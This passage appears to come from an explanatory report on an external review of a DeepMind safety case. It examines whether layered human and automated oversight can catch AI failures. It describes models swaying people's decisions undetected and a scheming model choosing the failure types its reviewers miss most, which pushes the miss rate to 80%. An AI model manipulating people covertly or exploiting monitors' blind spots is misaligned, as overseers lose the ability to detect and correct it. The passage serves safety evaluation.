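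The closest figure to a miss rate comes from a DeepMind test in which models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without being detected. Barrett and colleagues cite this as evidence that human oversight is vulnerable, but note that it may reflect persuasion or time pressure as much as stealth.

The review was limited to six people working about a day a week for three months, with little contact with DeepMind. They couldn't tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or only as research. Their criticism of the oversight claim doesn't depend on how the safety case was used, since the evidence is missing either way.

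Barrett and colleagues suggest that DeepMind provide evidence of how reviewers and automatic monitors perform under realistic, adversarial conditions, and evidence that the layers of oversight fail independently. Independence matters because three layers that each miss 10% of failures would together miss one in 1,000 if their misses were independent, but could miss one in 10 if they shared the same blind spots.

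A seeded test with withheld types would supply some of this evidence, but an average miss rate would not be enough, because a scheming model could choose the kinds of failure its reviewers are worst at noticing. In the example with four types of seed, the relevant miss rate would then be 80% instead of the average of 35%.
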